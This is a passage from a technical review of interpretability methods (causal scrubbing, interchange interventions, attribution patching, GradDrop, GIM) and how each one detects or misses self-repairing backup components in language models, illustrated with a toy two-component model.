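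GradDrop did slightly better than growth, averaging 6.86, and it selects heads without removing the primary set. Both averages depend heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was about 22. Without that model, they fall to 3.55 for growth and 3.76 for GradDrop. These results don't show that a researcher needs conditional co-ablation to find such heads.

The measure gives a higher score to heads whose removal does more damage, a criterion that Gong and colleagues reject on IOI. Removing the name-movers and the documented backups reduced accuracy to 71%, while removing the name-movers and the heads GradDrop selected reduced it to 18%. GradDrop's heads therefore score higher on damage, although removing them does not reproduce the effect of removing the known backups.

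A later application adds little evidence either way. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared an ordinary GPT-2 small with versions trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. A circuit needed 16,000 connections to reach 95% faithfulness on IOI in the ordinary model, but only 2,000 in the main resistant one. Elimadi used conditional co-ablation to check for backups, but the resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 components and were far from faithful in both models, so the check can't establish whether backups account for the difference at 95%.

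### Redundant components that are both active

Removing one component can also have no effect because another was already doing the same job. Chen and colleagues treat this redundancy as an OR gate and illustrate it with a one-layer transformer. The transformer adds the outputs of two attention heads and passes the sum, $x$, to a function that determines the type of gate. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER gate, where one outputs 1.5.

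| Gate | Function | Both heads on | Both off | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $1-\max(0,1-x)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | $\max(0,x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | $\max(0,x)$ | 2.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

A search based on removal therefore misses one or both of the heads that feed an OR gate. A greedy method such as ACDC drops whichever head it tests first and keeps the other. A gradient-based estimate measures each head's effect while the other is still on, so it misses both. Restoring one head at a time finds both inputs to an OR gate but can miss the inputs to an AND gate.

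Chen and colleagues propose searching for one circuit by removal (noising) and another by restoration (denoising), with the same number of connections in each. Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. If one circuit is much larger, its extra connections may include ADDER connections, which would then be mislabeled. To build a single circuit with ACDC, they add each connection's removal and restoration effects and prune the connection if the sum is below a threshold.

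They tested this in GPT-2 small on three tasks: IOI, comparing years, and subject-verb agreement. They used ACDC, a gradient-based method, and a method that learns which connections to keep to find circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for the gradient-based method, as expected if that method misses OR gates entirely.

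The combined circuits also varied less when Chen and colleagues repeated the search with 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the average difference between two circuits fell by 21.8 connections with ACDC, 4.7 with the gradient-based method and 89.6 with learned selection. The largest possible difference was 2,000 connections. The table lists only the reductions, so we can't tell from it how much variation remained.

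Using both directions barely changed faithfulness overall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. Their theory predicts equal faithfulness for searches that keep one input to each OR gate.

### Why restoration still misses a silent backup

$B$ is 0 in the intact model, so neither restoring it to that value nor removing it from the intact model changes anything. The combined method therefore finds redundancy between active components but misses a backup that is silent until something fails.

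Testing connections instead of components doesn't necessarily help. Cutting the connection from $A$ to $B$ has a large effect in the intact model, but ACDC starts with the connections nearest the output. It first cuts the connection from $B$ to the output and discards it because the output doesn't change. Cutting the connection from $A$ to $B$ then has no effect, so ACDC discards that as well.

Chen and colleagues' OR gates on IOI are consistent with this limitation. In their examples, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads feed one backup name-mover. The three name-movers feed the output through an ADDER gate, and none of the examples is an OR gate between the name-movers and their backups.

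Conditional co-ablation can find both kinds of redundancy. In the OR gate, removing one head raises the effect of the other from 0 to 1, although the second head still writes exactly what it wrote before. A larger effect therefore doesn't prove that a component changed its behaviour. Freezing can separate the two cases, because holding the second head at its intact value changes nothing, while holding $B$ at its intact value after removing $A$ reduces performance by 2.4.

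### Choosing what to remove

Gong and colleagues let the researcher choose the primary set and describe finding it automatically as a separate problem. Trying every set quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads. By their timings, testing all candidates against one set takes about 2.9 seconds on a single GPU, so all sets of three would take about 16 days. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and needs about three minutes per set, so the same search would take roughly 1,000 years.

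Removing one head at a time takes much less compute, and on IOI, removing just the strongest name-mover was enough to find most of the backups. But this method would miss a backup that responds only when several heads are removed together.

A researcher can use direct effects to identify a candidate primary set, as Gong and colleagues did when they recovered the three name-movers from the intact model. Total effects are less reliable here because self-repair reduces them. Direct effects miss the duplicate-token heads and others that act only through later components, so the researcher needs another reason to suspect those.

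## Does causal scrubbing detect repair?

Causal scrubbing usually doesn't detect a backup that is silent in the intact model, but it can accidentally trigger one and give it too much credit. The method tests a detailed hypothesis about how a model does a task. In a single run, it replaces every activation that should be replaceable without harming performance if the hypothesis is true. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the method as a standard alternative to the checks that researchers improvised for each new explanation.

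### From a hypothesis to a set of replacements

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph called the interpretation, and a rule that matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the model's graph. The nodes of the interpretation are features a person can understand, such as "the right name is Mary". Under the hypothesis, any component without a match in the interpretation is unimportant for the task.

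The hypothesis implies that a component's output on one prompt can replace its output on another if the component's feature has the same value on both. In one of Redwood's examples, a component checks whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3, so its output on (5, 6, 7) should be able to replace its output on (8, 0, 4). The hypothesis doesn't have to specify how the component encodes the feature.

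The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference prompt from the dataset.
2. For each important component that feeds the output, draw a new prompt on which its feature has the same value as on the reference prompt.
3. Go through that component's own inputs in the same way, with the new prompt as the reference, and continue back to the start of the model.
4. For all the unimportant components that feed the same node, draw one prompt at random and use the values they have on it.
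5. Compute the output, score it against the right answer for the original reference prompt, and repeat with many reference prompts.

A component that feeds several others gets separate prompts for each route. The algorithm therefore treats the model as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the prompt, as in path patching. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, point out that this lets a single run mix more prompts than ordinary patching could. It can also make the computing time grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

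The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

$L$ is the average loss, a measure of error, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the right answers among the prompts. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the intact one on average.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The first claim was that three heads pass the important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The second and third claims described how these heads get their information. Scrubbing recovered 88% of the loss under the first and second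 claims, 84% under the first and third, and 72% under all three. More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, and the hypothesis with all three claims mixed up to 51 different inputs in one run.

Redwood also used the scores to improve a hypothesis. A simple account of the induction heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of the loss. The score rose to 86% when the researchers revised the account to let information flow through more paths and to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

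### Scrubbing the two-component model

So far, the two-component model has mostly needed only one prompt, but causal scrubbing needs a dataset. Suppose half of the prompts have "Mary" as the right name and half have "John". Positive outputs favour "Mary" and negative ones favour "John". Let $s$ be 1 on a Mary prompt and −1 on a John prompt. $A$ writes $3s$, and $B$ reads both the prompt and $A$:

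$$B = s\cdot\max(0,\ 2.4 - sA).$$

The output is still $A + B$, and the margin is $s(A+B)$. $B$ writes 0 on every prompt in the dataset, so the margin is always 3. If $B$ instead reads a Mary prompt while receiving $A$'s output from a John prompt, it writes 2.4 + 3 = 5.4 towards "Mary".

Under the hypothesis that $A$ represents the right name and $B$ is unimportant, the algorithm replaces $A$'s output with its output on another prompt with the same right name, which is again $3s$. It replaces $B$'s output with its output on a random prompt. Whether this triggers repair depends on which version of $A$ the backup reads. In Redwood's pseudocode, an unimportant component runs from start to finish on its random prompt, so $B$ reads $A$'s output on that same prompt. That output matches the prompt, so $B$ writes 0 and the margin stays at 3. The hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it leaves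 out $B$'s role as a backup.

The table gives this result and the results for other hypotheses. The last column uses the log loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, which penalises wrong answers heavily but falls only slightly when a good margin grows.

| Hypothesis | $A$'s output to the total comes from | $A$'s output to $B$ comes from | Possible margins | Average margin recovered | Log loss recovered |
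|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only $A$ matters | a matching prompt | $B$'s own prompt | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| only $B$ matters, and $B$ includes everything that feeds it | a random prompt | $B$'s own prompt | 3, −3 | 0% | 0% |
| only $B$ matters, and $A$ is unimportant to it | a random prompt | another random prompt | 8.4, 3, 2.4, −3 | 90% | 50% |
| both matter, and $B$ depends on $A$ | a matching prompt | a prompt that matches $B$'s | 3 | 100% | 100% |
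| both matter, but $B$ does not depend on $A$ | a matching prompt | a random prompt | 8.4, 3 | 190% | 102% |

A hypothesis that leaves out $A$ can score 0% or 90%, depending on how the researcher draws the graph. If the node for $B$ includes all the earlier computation that $B$ uses, $B$ always receives a matching $A$ and writes nothing. Redwood drew the graph this way for the first claim about parentheses, where the node for each late head includes the layers before it. If $A$ is a separate input to $B$ and the hypothesis marks it as unimportant, the algorithm feeds $B$ a random version of $A$. Half the time, this version favours the wrong name, and $B$ writes 5.4 to correct it. The hypothesis scores 90% of the average margin for a response that never happens in the intact model.

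The last row shows the same thing with $A$ in the hypothesis. The researcher would see from the average margin of 190% that a link is missing, but would hardly see it from the log loss, because the intact model's loss is already close to zero.

Similar conditions for repair may have arisen in GPT-2 small. Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, later scrubbed the IOI circuit at Redwood. The circuit kept 50% of the intact margin, and 22% in a stricter version that kept only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads. Both scores are well below the 87% in Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, although the margins varied greatly between prompts. Variengien gives two likely reasons for the lower scores. Resampling probably does more damage here than mean ablation, and causal scrubbing keeps only the listed paths, whereas the faithfulness test kept every connection between the circuit's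 heads. If the hypothesis left out the connections from the name-movers to the backups, the backups would have received mismatched name-mover outputs, as $B$ does in the last row. Variengien doesn't report how the backups responded, but any repair was too small to offset the loss from the other paths.

The first row of the table also depends on a detail of the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) restates causal scrubbing so that it resamples every connection in the network, including those that feed unimportant components. $B$ could then receive a Mary prompt together with the output of $A$ from a John prompt, even when the hypothesis ignores $B$. With a reference prompt about Mary, $B$ would write nothing half of the time, 5.4 towards "Mary" a quarter of the time and 5.4 towards "John" the remaining quarter. The average margin is still 3, but the log loss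 recovered falls to 60%. This version would therefore reveal the omission of $B$ if the researcher also looked at the log loss.

### Is it a mistake to leave out the backup?

Redwood wanted to explain a model's average behaviour on a dataset. The write-up distinguishes two claims about a component: that its output carries no relevant information in the current model, and that deleting it would have no effect. Causal scrubbing tests the first, which is why it resamples outputs instead of setting them to zero. The first claim is true of $B$ on this dataset, because $B$'s output is always 0 and so cannot carry information about the right name. A perfect score for $A$ alone is therefore correct as a description of normal behaviour, but a researcher can't infer from it what will happen if $A$ is ablated or if a new kind of prompt makes $A$ fail.

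The score does reflect a backup that is used on some prompts in the dataset. Suppose $A$ writes nothing on one prompt in ten, and $B$ supplies 2.4 there. The intact margin averages 2.94. If the hypothesis leaves out $B$, scrubbing replaces $B$'s output with its output on random prompts, which favours the wrong name as often as the right one, so only $A$'s average of 2.7 remains. The hypothesis recovers 92% of the average margin. $B$ gets no credit for the rest of its capacity, which is never used on this dataset.

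Causal scrubbing also detects redundancy between active components. Jenner and colleagues describe a model that averages the outputs of two copies of a mechanism. If each copy writes $3s$ and the hypothesis mentions only one, scrubbing takes the other copy's output from a random prompt. The margin is then 3 or 0, with an average of 1.5, so the hypothesis recovers only 50%. But Jenner, speaking only for himself, is unsure whether a second copy should count as important if we only want to explain how the model behaves on actual inputs.

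A passing score is also weak evidence that everything in the hypothesis belongs there. In the table, adding $B$ and its link to $A$ leaves the score at 100%. Jenner and colleagues describe an extreme case, an interpretation in which every node keeps the whole input. All the information in every component then counts as important, so the algorithm can't replace any value with a different one, and the hypothesis always passes. The algorithm doesn't search for the smallest explanation, so the researcher chooses how much to include.

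### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple causal model accurately simplifies a neural network. In its main experiment, the interchange intervention, the experimenter patches activations from a source prompt into a base prompt, makes the corresponding change in the simple model, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Unlike causal scrubbing, interchange interventions include swaps that should change the answer.

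This difference lets us detect $B$. Suppose the simple model is "$A$ holds a name, and the output is that name", the base is a Mary prompt, and the source is a John prompt. When we insert $A$'s value from the source, the simple model predicts "John". In the network, $A$ now writes −3, but $B$ still reads the Mary prompt and writes 5.4, so the output is 2.4 in favour of "Mary". The prediction fails whenever the base and the source have different correct names, so if we draw both at random, the simple model and the network agree only half of the time. Causal scrubbing accepts the same hypothesis because it only replaces $A$ with a value that favours the same name.

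The result depends on swapping $A$ and letting $B$ respond. Swapping $B$ has no effect, since its value is 0 on every prompt. Geiger and colleagues note that an interchange intervention never changes a vector that has the same value for all inputs. An experimenter who tested only $B$, the suspected backup, would therefore conclude that it does nothing.

Running the model on a Mary prompt with $A$'s output taken from a John prompt puts it in a state that no prompt in the dataset produces. A researcher who only wants to know how the model arrives at its usual answers could reasonably call $B$'s response in that state irrelevant. But the response matters to someone who wants to change the model's answer by editing $A$.

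### Errors that cancel

Redwood Research warned from the start that causal scrubbing may accept a false or incomplete hypothesis. One reason is that a hypothesis may omit components that suppress the right answer, such as the negative name-movers its write-up cites. Causal scrubbing then takes their outputs from random prompts, so they no longer consistently oppose the right answer. This inflates the score, which can hide that the hypothesis also omits components that help. When the eraser $E$ replaces $B$, a hypothesis that mentions only $A$ gets the same inflated score of 333% as on the faithfulness test.

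Resampling can also reduce harmful noise. Suppose two unwanted terms are either both 1 or both −1, at random. Their sum has a variance of 4. If the algorithm draws them from separate prompts, the variance drops to 2, and the scrubbed model may do better than it should. According to the write-up, the method also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, and it can make a swap only if the dataset contains a suitable prompt.

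Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built models with known answers to look for such failures. In one case, the model should return the exclusive or of two bits but returns the first bit, so it is wrong half of the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first, so the output becomes random and is still wrong half of the time. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the loss, although it mispredicts the model's output on half of the inputs.

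In Scheurer and colleagues' second case, a model adds up a list of numbers and gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1 and is irrelevant under the hypothesis. When scrubbing replaces it, the error falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter and stays at 2 in the rest, so the average error is still 2. They recommend checking the loss on individual examples, and warn that cancellation is more likely when the model does poorly on the task.

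Checking individual examples would reveal the problem with the hypothesis that scores 90% in the table, since its margins range from −3 to 8.4. It would not help with the hypothesis that omits $B$, because that margin is exactly 3 every time and there are no differences to cancel out in the average. In Redwood's version of the algorithm, $B$ never receives an input that makes it respond.

In a reply to Scheurer and colleagues' post, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the method, suggested searching for the allowed swaps that make a hypothesis look worst, instead of drawing swaps at random. This resembles a proposal in the original write-up, where an adversary adds details to the hypothesis to change the score as much as possible. Either approach could find $B$, but only if the adversary may choose $B$'s two inputs separately. On a Mary prompt, the adversary could then give $B$ a John prompt and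 $A$'s output for Mary. $B$ would write 5.4 towards "John", and the margin would fall to −2.4. If $B$ has to run on one whole prompt, even the worst choice leaves the margin at 0.

According to another reply, Redwood compares average losses because models contain random interference between features. A hypothesis that doesn't reproduce this noise will look bad on individual examples even if it correctly identifies the mechanism. A stricter comparison would catch more false hypotheses, but it would also reject some useful ones.

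### What became of the method

In a later comment, one of the method's authors admitted to having misunderstood what the scores mean. An explanation that scores 50% could be mostly right but miss minor factors, or it could be basically wrong. The author proposed judging explanations by their practical use, for example by whether they help someone construct inputs that fool the model.

In his review of the work, Shlegeris still calls the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he regards the work's main results as negative, and they contributed to Redwood's decision to stop working on interpretability. He saw little follow-up by others, and suspected that the method put researchers off because it is awkward to implement and makes their explanations look bad. A reply to the review lists several uses on very small models, including one where explanations of modular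 arithmetic held up well.

Causal scrubbing doesn't seem to have become a standard test since then. The circuit studies from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections mostly report simpler faithfulness scores, and Geiger and colleagues discuss the method as theory without running new experiments. So it is unclear how often causal scrubbing would miss or trigger backups in current language models.

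To study redundancy, *ScrubID* collects circuits that are almost equally faithful and measures how much they disagree, including about which components are necessary. It checks these measures on artificial models with planted redundancy and applies them to IOI and two other tasks. The two-component model would produce such a disagreement, because $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ both score well on the usual faithfulness test but have no component in common.

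## When does attribution patching miss a repaired component, and when does it overstate one?

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component's output without running the model separately for each component. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when the component's output changes slightly. If a later component already opposes the first one in the intact model, the gradient includes that opposition, so the estimate is small even when the first component's output is large. If a backup component is inactive in the intact model, the gradient does not include its effect, so the estimate is larger than the actual effect of removing the first component.

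Counted as a loss, the score of component $k$ is

$$\text{score}_k = (C_k - \tilde C_k)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial C_k},$$

where $C_k$ is its intact output, $\tilde C_k$ is the replacement, and the last factor is the gradient in the intact model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, credit Neel Nanda with this form of the method, and add that researchers had used similar formulas to prune neural networks.

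Attribution patching is faster than exact patching. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every component in one backward pass, so a pair of prompts needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Exact patching needs a forward pass for each component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position as one component.

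### Where the gradient is taken

In the two-component model, $B$ writes nothing while $A$ is above 2.4. Lowering $A$ slightly from 3 therefore lowers the output by the same amount, and the gradient is 1. Below 2.4, $B$ makes up for every further loss, so the gradient is 0. With the eraser $E$, which writes −0.7 times what $A$ writes, the output is always $0.3A$ and the gradient is always 0.3. Multiplying each gradient by 3, the change in $A$, gives these scores:

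| Gradient taken | $A$ with backup $B$ | $A$ with eraser $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| at the intact value, $A = 3$ | 3 | 0.9 |
| at the ablated value, $A = 0$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| averaged from 0 to 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *true total effect* | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *true direct effect* | 3 | 3 |

With the backup, the ordinary score equals $A$'s direct effect, which is five times its total effect. Taking the gradient at the ablated value gives $A$ a score of zero. Averaging the gradient along the path gives the total effect exactly, because the gradient is 1 along one fifth of the path and 0 along the rest. With the eraser, every version gives the total effect, and none of them shows that $A$ writes 3.

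The error therefore depends on the shape of the response and the point at which the researcher takes the gradient, not on the size of the compensation. If most compensation is as gradual as Ahmad and colleagues found when models judged factual claims, ordinary attribution patching will mostly include it.

$B$ itself scores 0. The gradient for $B$ is 1, but its output is 0 before and after the ablation, so the gradient is multiplied by a difference of 0.

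A researcher can detect the eraser with little computation by comparing $A$'s direct effect with its attribution score, both measured on the intact model. The direct effect is 3 and the attribution score is 0.9, so the compensation is 2.1. The same comparison shows no compensation when $B$ is the second component, because both numbers are 3.

### Scores for connections

Edge attribution patching applies the formula to connections, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Hanna and colleagues credit this version to Nanda as well, and report that Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it to recover most of the components in circuits found by hand.

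Scoring each of a component's connections separately can distinguish what the component writes to the output from how other components respond to it. With the eraser, the edge from $A$ to the output scores 3 and the edge from $A$ to $E$ scores −2.1, and both values are exact. With the backup, the edge from $A$ to the output again scores 3, but the edge from $A$ to $B$ scores 0 because $B$ is switched off in the intact model and a small change in its input has no effect. Cutting that edge would raise the output by 2.4.

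Hanna and colleagues address such zero gradients with integrated gradients, a technique first developed for scoring input tokens. They average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

$$\text{score}_{u\to v} = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial Y\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the original and altered prompts, $z_v$ is the receiver's input, and $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the two prompts. Each blend mixes the two prompts' token vectors in some proportion, so the model processes inputs that don't correspond to any actual text. Hanna and colleagues use five blends.

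If $A$ grows steadily from 0 to 3 and $B$ responds as usual, the gradient at $B$'s input is −1 over four fifths of the path, so the edge from $A$ to $B$ scores −2.4, which is correct. A small number of steps gives only an approximation. With four steps, at $A$ = 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, one gradient in four comes from the region where $B$ is silent, instead of one in five, so $A$'s overall score is 0.75 instead of 0.6.

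In this example, $B$ writes 0 on the original prompt and 2.4 on the altered one, so its edge to the output also scores −2.4. A search that keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores could therefore include $B$. If the altered prompt contained no name for $B$ to copy, $B$ would write nothing on either prompt, and its edge to the output would score 0. Hanna and colleagues prune components with no outgoing edges in the circuit, so they could then remove $B$ even if the edge from $A$ to $B$ had a high score.

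Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that blending whole prompts changes all components together, so the score mixes a component's own effect with its interactions. In Chen and colleagues' OR gate, either of two heads is enough for the full output of 1. If only one head varies, its average gradient is 0, which equals its total effect. If both heads grow from 0 to 1 together, the output reaches 1 halfway along and stays there. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each head scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the loss from removing both heads. A researcher who wants to find redundant components may prefer these scores, but they do not estimate the effect of removing one head.

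Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by testing the circuits each method produced. Blending helped most where ordinary gradients failed badly. On subject-verb agreement, edge attribution patching found no faithful circuit until it could keep 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning removed the entire circuit. The other methods avoided this because they gave a high score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, and the task requires that edge. On the task of naming a capital's country, blending raised faithfulness by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.

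On IOI, however, both gradient methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored on the margin, while circuits built from exact patching soon passed 0.8. On the capitals and year-comparison tasks, exact scores were not clearly better than blended gradients. Exact scores for single edges also leave out interactions between edges.

The output measure can also make every gradient vanish. Some researchers measure how far the patched model's probabilities diverge from the intact model's. This divergence reaches its minimum, zero, at the intact model, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Blended prompts avoid the problem because their gradients are taken away from that minimum.

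### Two ways to miss a component

Kramár and colleagues studied where attribution patching gives very low scores to components with large effects. They compared its rankings with exact activation patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They care more about these misses than about scores that are too high, because they recommend checking the top-ranked components afterwards by patching them. Checking an overstated component like $A$ takes one extra run, but components that score too low are never checked.

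The first kind of miss occurs in attention. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one position already has nearly all the weight, small changes in its score barely affect the weights. If there are two positions and the first score is higher by 6, the first position has a weight of 0.9975. Replacing its key with one that makes the scores equal lowers that weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015, about 3% of the true change. In the opposite direction, from equal scores to a lead of 6, the gradient predicts a rise of 1.5, about three times the true change.

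This error is unrelated to repair by other components. Kramár and colleagues remove it by calculating the new attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key, then multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Attribution patching can also miss a component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either one can remove most of the estimate. Suppose the direct effect is 3 and later components offset 2.7 of it, so the total effect is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the offset by 10%, the estimated indirect effect is −2.97 and the score is 0.03. That is a tenth of the total effect, which is itself a tenth of the direct effect. If the gradient instead understates the offset by 10%, the score is 0.57, nearly twice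 the total effect.

To prevent such misses, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the scores while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. Blocking a layer amounts to holding its output at the intact value. They call this GradDrop, and combine the results for a model with $L$ layers as

$$\text{GradDrop score}_k = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\text{score}_k \text{ with layer } \ell \text{ blocked}\big|.$$

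The average divides by $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0. Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative results from cancelling again. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, but reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the added computation. AtP\* is attribution patching with both the attention correction and GradDrop.

### Does GradDrop give credit for the direct effect?

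GradDrop moves the score of a compensated component towards its direct effect, but usually only a little. Suppose a 12-layer model has $A$ in one layer, the eraser $E$ in a later one and ten layers that do not respond to $A$. The direct effect of $A$ is 3 and its ordinary score is 0.9. Blocking the eraser's layer gives 3, blocking any of the other ten gives 0.9, and blocking $A$'s own layer gives 0. These sum to 12, and dividing by 11 gives a GradDrop score of 1.09.

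More generally, suppose each indirect route passes through only one later layer and no blocked score is negative. The formula then simplifies to

$$\text{GradDrop score} = \text{score} + \frac{\text{direct effect} - \text{score}}{L-1}.$$

In a 12-layer model, GradDrop closes 9% of the gap, whether the compensation comes from one later layer or several. It closes less in deeper models. Blocking the layer that contains the backup $B$ changes nothing because the gradient there is already zero, so $A$'s score stays at 3.

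Adding a small share of a large gap can be enough to reveal a component that ordinary attribution patching missed. In the example with a score of 0.03, GradDrop adds 0.27, which happens to give the true total of 0.3. If the ordinary score had been the correct 0.3, GradDrop would have raised it to 0.55. The method makes a component with heavy cancellation harder to overlook, but its score measures neither the direct nor the total effect.

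GradDrop lowers the scores of components that work only through later layers. If a signal must pass through three later layers of a 12-layer model, blocking the gradient at any one of them gives 0, and the combined score falls to 8/11 of its ordinary value.

As evidence that cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect in Pythia-12B. They used one pair of prompts, in which the model names the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected, and the median was 0.77 among all neurons with a direct effect.

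The first two neurons fit the explanation well. Removing them changed the output by only 19% and 8% of their direct effects. (In the two-component model, the ratio for $A$ is 5 with the backup and 3.3 with the eraser.) The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, so if cancellation caused that miss too, it must have been between two indirect routes. Three neurons on one pair of prompts are a small sample, and Kramár and colleagues find that cancellation tends to depend on the prompts. When they averaged over many pairs, GradDrop helped less. For sets of prompts, they recommend the attention correction without GradDrop when scoring heads, and ordinary attribution patching when scoring neurons.

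Kramár and colleagues acknowledge McGrath and colleagues' finding that activation patching gives a component a low score when other components compensate for its direct effect. They accept that this could count as another kind of miss and suggest that GradDrop partly makes up for it. But they doubt that the miss matters much, because direct effects are easy to calculate exactly and leave out components that act only through others.

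Their check for remaining misses detects a silent backup better than the scores do. It patches random subsets of components and compares the average loss when a given component is in the subset with the average when it is not. The comparison is accurate if effects add up. Otherwise, they prove, it is off by the component's interactions multiplied by $p$, the probability of including each component. In the two-component model, $A$ gets $0.6 + 2.4p$ and $B$ gets $2.4p$. At $p = 0.1$, $B$ scores 0.24, while every gradient score from the intact model gives it 0. The $2.4p$ term biases estimates of total effects, but it comes entirely from the backup. Such a term shrinks quickly if the backup responds only when several components are missing, since a subset contains three particular components with probability $p^3$, or one in a thousand at $p = 0.1$.

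### Redundancy inside an attention head

A single head can also compensate for a deletion when the softmax moves attention from one position to another. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) gives an example with three positions. The head's attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it would copy from the positions are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we delete the first position's score before the softmax, all the attention moves to the second position and the output is still 1. Deleting only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If we delete both, all the attention moves to the third position and the output drops to 0.

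The gradient is zero as well. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, and $g_j$ the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight. The gradient for the score $a_j$ that goes into the softmax then simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big).$$

An attention score has influence only if its position contributes more or less than the weighted average of all positions. When every position with substantial weight provides the same information, that difference is zero, so any component that helped produce those scores through the queries or keys also looks unimportant.

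Attribution patching is correct here if credit is judged by single removals, since the total effect is zero. Edin and colleagues reject that standard for positions that were already contributing. To give such positions some credit, GIM (gradient interaction modifications) runs the model normally but recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature when computing gradients. This spreads attention more evenly and gives positions with different values more influence on the average.

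Suppose the weights are instead 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The ordinary gradient for the first score is about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, which Edin and colleagues use, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the gradient rises to about 0.03 (leaving out a constant factor of one half from the temperature itself). This is still tiny compared with the loss of 0.99 from deleting both scores. If the third weight is exactly 0, as in the original example, the temperature makes no difference.

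GIM also treats the normalisation's divisor as a constant, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda count as self-repair. Their last-layer head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.21 then gets a score of 0.5. Finally, GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, such as attention weights and values, because otherwise each signal would get credit for the whole product.

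To see how common the redundancy is, Edin and colleagues deleted the two largest scores in many attention patterns, first separately and then together. They measured the change within the head, without running the rest of the model, to keep other components from compensating. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a claim-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They had selected patterns in which several positions contributed substantially, so the result does not establish how often this happens across all heads.

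They then tested how well GIM ranks input tokens by removing the highest-ranked tokens one after another and averaging the share of the output lost. On the same model and task, GIM scored 0.62, AttnLRP (an earlier method that also modifies backpropagation) 0.60, an unmodified gradient method 0.39 and integrated gradients 0.28. For this model's internal representations, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones.

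Much of the gain came from freezing the divisor and halving the gradients, neither of which addresses redundancy in attention. Raising the temperature helped further in most models but sometimes hurt in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues say they cannot prove that countering self-repair is why the higher temperature helps, since it also changes the gradients in other ways.

### Adding curvature

Zhang and Wang take the opposite aim and try to match single removals more closely. Attribution patching treats the response to a change as a straight line, so their correction adds a term for its curvature. If $d$ is the difference $C_k - \tilde C_k$, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, all at the intact value, the corrected score is

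$$g\cdot d - \tfrac12\, d^{\top}H\,d.$$

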